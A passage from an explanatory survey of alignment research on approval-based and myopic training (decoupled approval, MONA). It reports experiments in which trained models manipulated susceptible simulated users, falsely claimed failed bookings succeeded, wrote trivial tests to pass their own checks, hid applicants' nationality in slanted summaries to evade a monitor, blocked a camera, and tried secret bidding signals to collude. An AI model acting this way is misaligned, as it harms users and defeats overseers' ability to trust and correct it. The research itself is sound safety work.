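The proof also fails if an action raises the score for that action in particular. Suppose the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing the button. An assistant might similarly recommend a game so persuasively that the user becomes keener on game recommendations but not on anything else. If the agent presses with probability p, the average push under decoupled training is

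p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 10%, so the agent learns to press the button more, and negative when p is below 10%, so the agent learns to stop. Ordinary approval training gives 9p(1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the agent always learns to press the button more. Decoupling therefore still helps if the agent starts out rarely taking such actions. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind holds more generally, but they haven't proved it.

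The threshold disappears if the effect is permanent. After one press, pressing scores 10 every time it is rated, whatever the agent has just done, while working still scores 1. Training then favours pressing the button, however rarely the agent does it. The same would happen with the assistant if its user acquired a lasting taste for the game.

Decoupled approval also depends on the user judging actions correctly in advance. If the user would happily approve the game without foreseeing months of wasted evenings, training will make the recommendation more likely, even without tampering. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example of how short-sighted optimisation can reward harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes users trust later recommendations less, and a system that optimises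 only the next click doesn't account for that loss. Optimising over a longer period would account for it, but would also give the system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence.

### Which version of the user counts

When an agent changes what its user wants, it may be unclear which feedback is corrupt. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, she may be sincerely satisfied with the result, even though it would have horrified her before.

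A reward function that can change over time can model how an agent influences its own approval. Suppose a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so he rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

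Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please later |
| The user at the end | The agent gains from any change that the changed user endorses |
| The user at the start | The agent holds the user to old preferences after a real change of mind |
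| The user as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help the user develop any further, and some harmful influence remains |
| Every possible version of the user, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Designing an agent to ignore a person's later preferences doesn't remove its incentive to change them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him to become one, which turns him into someone who wishes the assistant hadn't.

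Uesato and colleagues want the assistant to follow the user's current preferences without having an incentive to influence them. This aim is sensible over an afternoon, but over several years the assistant's own earlier actions partly shape those preferences. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

### Learning which users to manipulate

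Language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them, at least when those people are simulated. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, in conversations that began from a large set of generated situations.
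2. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

In the four kinds of conversation, users asked for therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on whether to do something risky, or opinions on politics. At first, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the model learned to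 claim that the booking had succeeded.

Since few people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, the researchers also simulated a mixed population of therapy users, in which most rated replies sensibly and a susceptible minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the rest. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

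The model could learn without a profile that mentioned gullibility. In a population split evenly between the two groups, it learned even faster when the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue. When it had no clue at the start, it relied on the conversation itself and was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

Neither attempted fix was reliable. The researchers first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even before this fix, those tests had often missed the problem.

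They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best throughout. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this more often, even though they had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and had given hiding those errors as an example of deception.

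Williams and colleagues call all this feedback gaming, because the model mostly exploits the way users already rate rather than changing the users. Decoupled approval would do little to prevent it. Even if the model only proposed a reply, a user who wants encouragement to gamble would approve of an encouraging one, and a user who can't see the booking tool would approve of a false confirmation. Decoupled approval might help more with the risky advice. In those simulations, users who followed harmful advice enjoyed themselves and then rated later replies more highly, so the model gained by changing what they did.

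The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic, such as the tool that always failed. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 also became much more harmful, so the result did not depend on one model.

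### What real users reward

Real ratings contain at least some of the same incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that the AI might disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation in every category the researchers examined. The ratings came only from users who chose to give one, and the study did not train a model on them.

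*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used real reactions from its chatbot's users to build an approval model, which predicts when a user will give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction. Meta then used these predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, putting a small weight on the predictions during training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the larger increase amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

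The approval model had correctly predicted that real users would react more favourably. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When the researchers optimised too hard, the chatbot also began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so an affectionate farewell can earn one without making the conversation more useful. This is far milder than encouraging theft, though the published results are averages and wouldn't show whether the chatbot treated a small group differently.

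The team behind another commercial chatbot did not train directly on such predictions. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), models that predicted thumbs-up ratings or continued conversation largely agreed with the team's main approval model, but were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Their scores reflected the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood instead of the quality of the latest reply. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to reward the final answer, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above clarifying questions. A coding agent trained on that signal would learn not to ask which branches the programmer meant. The team kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

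## Rewarding each step by foresight instead of outcome

A clarifying question is valuable because it leads to better work later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the question with some of the reward for that work. An overseer can also credit it before the work is done, by judging that it looks useful. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a training method in which all the foresight comes from such judgements.

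MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high training score through behaviour its designers did not want. Reward hacking is multi-step when it needs at least two actions that work only in combination. For example, an agent might write an easy test for its own program and then write a bad program that passes. The easy test would gain little without the program, and the program would fail a proper test. Developers usually notice such behaviour and change the reward, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices.

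### Two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the return, so the discounted rewards of all later steps count towards each action. A MONA agent instead maximises

r(s, a) + F(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and F is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the branch-cleaning example, listing the branches first has no immediate reward but a high forecast. The overseer may listen to the agent's reasons, consult experts or spend days on the forecast, but must not look at what the action actually leads to.

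The researchers' first experiment uses the example of an agent that writes its own tests. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. With invented scores, the two objectives compare the agent's options for the first step as follows:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090 |
| Score for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
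| Total that ordinary training maximises | 0.795 | 1.090 |
| Score that MONA maximises at the first step | 0.095 | 0.090 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the trivial tests, while MONA slightly favours the thorough ones. The overseer needs only a small preference for thorough tests, and doesn't have to realise that trivial tests make the program easy to write. If the overseer slightly preferred the trivial tests, MONA would teach the agent to write those instead.

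Scoring every step does not prevent the problem if training still adds up the scores. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan that developers who score the individual steps of reasoning models typically add up those scores. Chatbot training is already close to MONA, because people usually rate single replies and the chatbot learns to get a higher rating for each one. MONA therefore matters mainly for agents that take many steps.

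A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose F is the total reward that an expert would go on to collect after the action. The agent then picks the best action at each step as if the expert will take over afterwards, and the researchers prove that it collects at least as much reward as the expert on average. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match it. If F comes from the best possible policy, the agent's policy is also the best possible. But these results measure success by the reward as the designers wrote it, so if a hack maximises that reward, the hack will get the highest "ideal" forecast.

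### What the agent gains by controlling

The researchers use a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a score that counts in its training. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state:

action → current state → next state → … → later reward

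By the theorem, an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control the current and all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and approval count for an action, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but nothing later.

MONA keeps later scores from reinforcing an action, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who rates its current action. Decoupled approval instead prevents an action from influencing its own score.

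The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, the action can again affect the approval through those states. An agent without an incentive to set up a hack may also do so by accident, if the first step of the hack scores well for some other reason. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but they could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

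### Programs that pass the agent's own tests

The first experiment represents a developer who needs the agent to help check its own work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

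The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using the same scores. After about 500 training steps, the agents given ordinary training wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a list-sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the programs returned a constant. The agents given ordinary training did better than the MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but did not learn to rely on them.

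Trivial tests are valid and correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agents avoided them. Filan asked Lindner about this, and Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. The researchers did not try a score based strictly on correctness, which might even favor trivial tests because they are harder to get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can preserve an overseer's weak preference for good work, which ordinary training overrides, but not what happens when the overseer has no such preference.

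MONA also did not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In some cases, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. But under ordinary training, the penalty probably increased the incentive to write trivial tests, because returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

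### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The designers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality. They generated the applications so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A separate model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for mentioning or hinting at nationality.

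The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agents scored almost perfectly, which is impossible without using nationality. But the monitor deducted almost nothing from either group. When the researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, the scores of the ordinarily trained agents fell sharply, while those of the MONA agents hardly changed.

The ordinarily trained agents apparently hid nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, an agent summarized two applications that differed only in nationality. It wrote that the Welsh applicant had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" but that the English one had "very little disposable income". In the artificial data, the correct decision was to accept the Welsh applicant.

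This hack became multi-step only gradually. When the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini, it initially made nearly as many correct decisions as the agent, because a slanted summary was enough to influence any reader. Later, the gap between the agent and the copy widened, which suggests the agent had learned to decode its own summaries.

The researchers later found that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one experiment, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The result was nearly the same. The ordinarily trained agent still left nationality out of its summaries and still encoded it in other ways, probably because Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality, perhaps due to its earlier safety training, and so rarely discovered that mentioning it earned points.

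The hidden encoding therefore came from the reward for correct decisions, combined with a habit the model already had, and not from the monitor's penalty. Removing a monitor may not make an agent's reasoning more open, and reasoning can become hidden without training against a monitor. The approval also contributed little, since almost no summary mentioned nationality and the monitor gave nearly all of them the same score. The MONA agent's summaries seem to have stayed neutral because nothing in its training rewarded it for slanting them.

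### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner, and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the attempt ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An attempt lasted at most 50 moves, so the agent lost less than 0.5 points for the extra moves and gained 1 for the second box.

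The approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box. The researchers added random errors to this approval to represent an overseer with poor foresight. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count in training, from one step (MONA) to the whole attempt. With accurate approval, agents with a short horizon behaved as intended, while those with a long one blocked the camera. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

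In a version that needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the agent began to hack only at a longer horizon. Developers would find this hard to apply in practice because they don't know how many steps an undiscovered hack will take. A longer horizon also doesn't always earn more reward. In one simple constructed problem, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91.

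MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in one box instead. However, all the approval came from a policy that already stopped at one box. A real overseer would have to work out the right behaviour.

### Approval from a rehearsal

An overseer might try to forecast better by simulating what comes next. In a test of this on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary received the score that the decision earned. The agent's training was still myopic, and the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate with it. Even so, the agent learned to slant its summaries by nationality, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the slant.

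This follows from the diagram of incentives, in which the summary influenced the frozen copy's decision, which determined the approval, so the agent gained by influencing that decision. Doing so required only a reader who would respond to the summary's tone, not a future version of the agent that could decode it.

*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Its three main experiments used the overseer's forecast of how useful the action would be to the agent.

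| How the overseer produces approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score that comes from a hack |
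| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and uses the result | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Identical to ordinary training |

Better forecasts can make approval less safe. In a prediction market, for example, traders betting on the score of a loan summary might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see the prediction and approve the summary without knowing what the traders had noticed.

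### Foresight or hindsight

These findings seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where raters who saw how a purchase turned out trained a much better chatbot than raters who had to guess. Overseers who rely on foresight are vulnerable to an agent that makes bad advice sound good. Showing raters the outcome fixed this problem in the simulated shop.

The argument for judging steps by foresight is that an overseer who sees only a good result will reward every step that led to it, including steps they would have rejected in advance. The researchers regard flattery as a single-step problem and would rather solve it by helping overseers judge better than by showing them outcomes.

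Both results make sense given what the outcomes measured. The shop's outcome showed whether a product met the customer's needs, which the designers cared about. In the loan task, the outcome was agreement with biased answers, and the designers did not want the agent to match those answers by using nationality. Hindsight helps when the outcome is a good measure of success and the agent can't distort it. When the outcome rewards something the designers don't want, hindsight passes that error on to the agent. A developer has to decide whether the overseer's forecasts or the outcome measure is less reliable, and the answer may differ between tasks.

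One compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of an action. In the discussion of a blog post about *MONA*, Rohin Shah, another of the researchers, recommends this for agents that use a computer. If an agent that is supposed to book a table clicks on the restaurant's menu, the overseer sees the menu open before rating the click. This prevents simple mistakes without revealing how the task ends, but only mistakes that show up immediately.

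### A learned approval model

The camera experiment used an ideal forecast with known amounts of error. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this forecast with a learned approval model. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that each action came from an attempt with the intended behaviour and from one with a hack. The approval was the difference between these probabilities.

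| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

Only the last row is a new experiment. The first two rows are results that DeepMind had released with its code, so they confirm what the original data show but are not a replication.

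The run was far too short to establish that learned approval is safe or that it makes agents much less capable. It lasted 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 attempts at the full 50 moves. In 88.1% of its attempts, the agent neither hacked nor did what the designers wanted. It could barely push one box into a hole, so it is unlikely to have learned to block a camera first. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have made the agent more capable or brought back the hacking. Most of the results also come from single runs, which can vary a lot.

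The classifiers' training examples also identified which attempts were hacks, information that many overseers would lack. MONA's main attraction is that it might work even when nobody can recognise a hack. A stronger test would train the approval model on people's forecasts of which moves look useful, without any data on how the attempts ended.

### Good plans that overseers would reject

Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, a MONA agent tends to miss good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. A well-known example of such a plan is move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. The MONA researchers think MONA could hardly have produced it, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

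Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a good example. Lee and the commentators were surprised by the move but took it seriously as soon as they saw it. An overseer only has to recognise a good move, which is easier than finding one. Other innovations by Go programs were harder to appreciate, but Filan thinks looking about ten moves ahead would often have been enough to see their value. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, and expects MONA agents could become considerably better than people at some tasks.

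Filan suggested an experiment that could measure how much performance MONA gives up. Someone could train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and see how far it surpassed the amateur. Go would suit this because the rules determine who won, so any gap in strength between the MONA program and an ordinarily trained one would show how much good play the restriction had ruled out. The experiment would be less informative about safety, since winning at Go is what the designers want.

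A developer can also adjust the length of a step. An overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its work after a day. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room to hide a hack within a single step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For an agent with access to a shared server, even a single command may be too long a step, because it can delete thirty branches.

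In 2025, the researchers thought it better to monitor the AI systems then in use and correct any reward hacking than to use MONA, since mistakes were usually detectable and not catastrophic. They were concerned about more capable agents that learn to evade monitoring. Suppose an agent meant to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for compressing the code only if the overseer thought doing so looked useful.

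### Ngo's doubts about myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that overseers who judge actions by their likely consequences recreate the incentives of ordinary training. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing, expect the finished book to sell well, and approve. If the book turns out to be propaganda for AI, the overseer has rewarded the first step of a long plan without recognising the plan. Ngo thought this would be hard to avoid, because an overseer has to predict which actions lead to good outcomes in order to train a capable agent. An agent that learns to produce those outcomes may also learn to acquire resources and influence along the way.

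Before the work on MONA, Shah argued in a reply to Ngo that a mistake in approval is less likely to reward a catastrophe than a mistake in an ordinary reward. If an agent is rewarded for each berry it collects, it might get the most reward by taking over the world to collect them. An overseer approving each action would refuse when the agent began to take over. Shah also expected overseers to have help from AI, which could make them more capable than the agent they judged.

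Lindner concedes to Filan that the best policy under MONA might include a multi-step hack, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. The first steps of a hack usually look strange, and an overseer who doesn't understand them has no reason to rate them above ordinary work. Filan's counterexample is an AI that makes chemicals and happens to discover a slightly intoxicating one. An overseer who imagines feeling good after taking it may approve, and training would then push the AI towards stronger versions, one small step at a time. Lindner answers only that such cases should be rare.

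The danger in these stories is that an overseer will foresee the high score but not the bad method, and so approve the plan. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the plan, and one who sees how it works will reject it. Lindner thinks people seldom foresee the result without the method when they imagine a plan step by step. This may happen more often when an agent delegates work. For example, an overseer might approve of hiring a contractor to raise sales because contractors usually deliver, without knowing how this one will do it.

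Ngo also worries that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. An agent could acquire long-term goals from its earlier training, or develop them because pursuing goals is a generally useful ability. It might then choose an action that commits its future self to those goals, even though MONA doesn't reward this. In their post about *MONA*, the researchers call this a reasonable concern. They don't think it will necessarily happen, but they offer no guarantee against it. MONA changes what training rewards, so it can't be expected to remove goals if an agent earns at least as much reward by pursuing them as it would with the intended ones.

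The experiments can't show how common such problems would be, because the researchers designed the tasks to make reward hacking easy to produce and observe. They also tested an auction between two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to show that they could pay a lot, but they always went back to competing. Agents trained with MONA also competed, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner told Filan that the team had planned much more realistic tasks, but that the language models of the time explored too few sensible strategies for any reinforcement learning to work well on those tasks. He expected such tests to be much easier with newer models.
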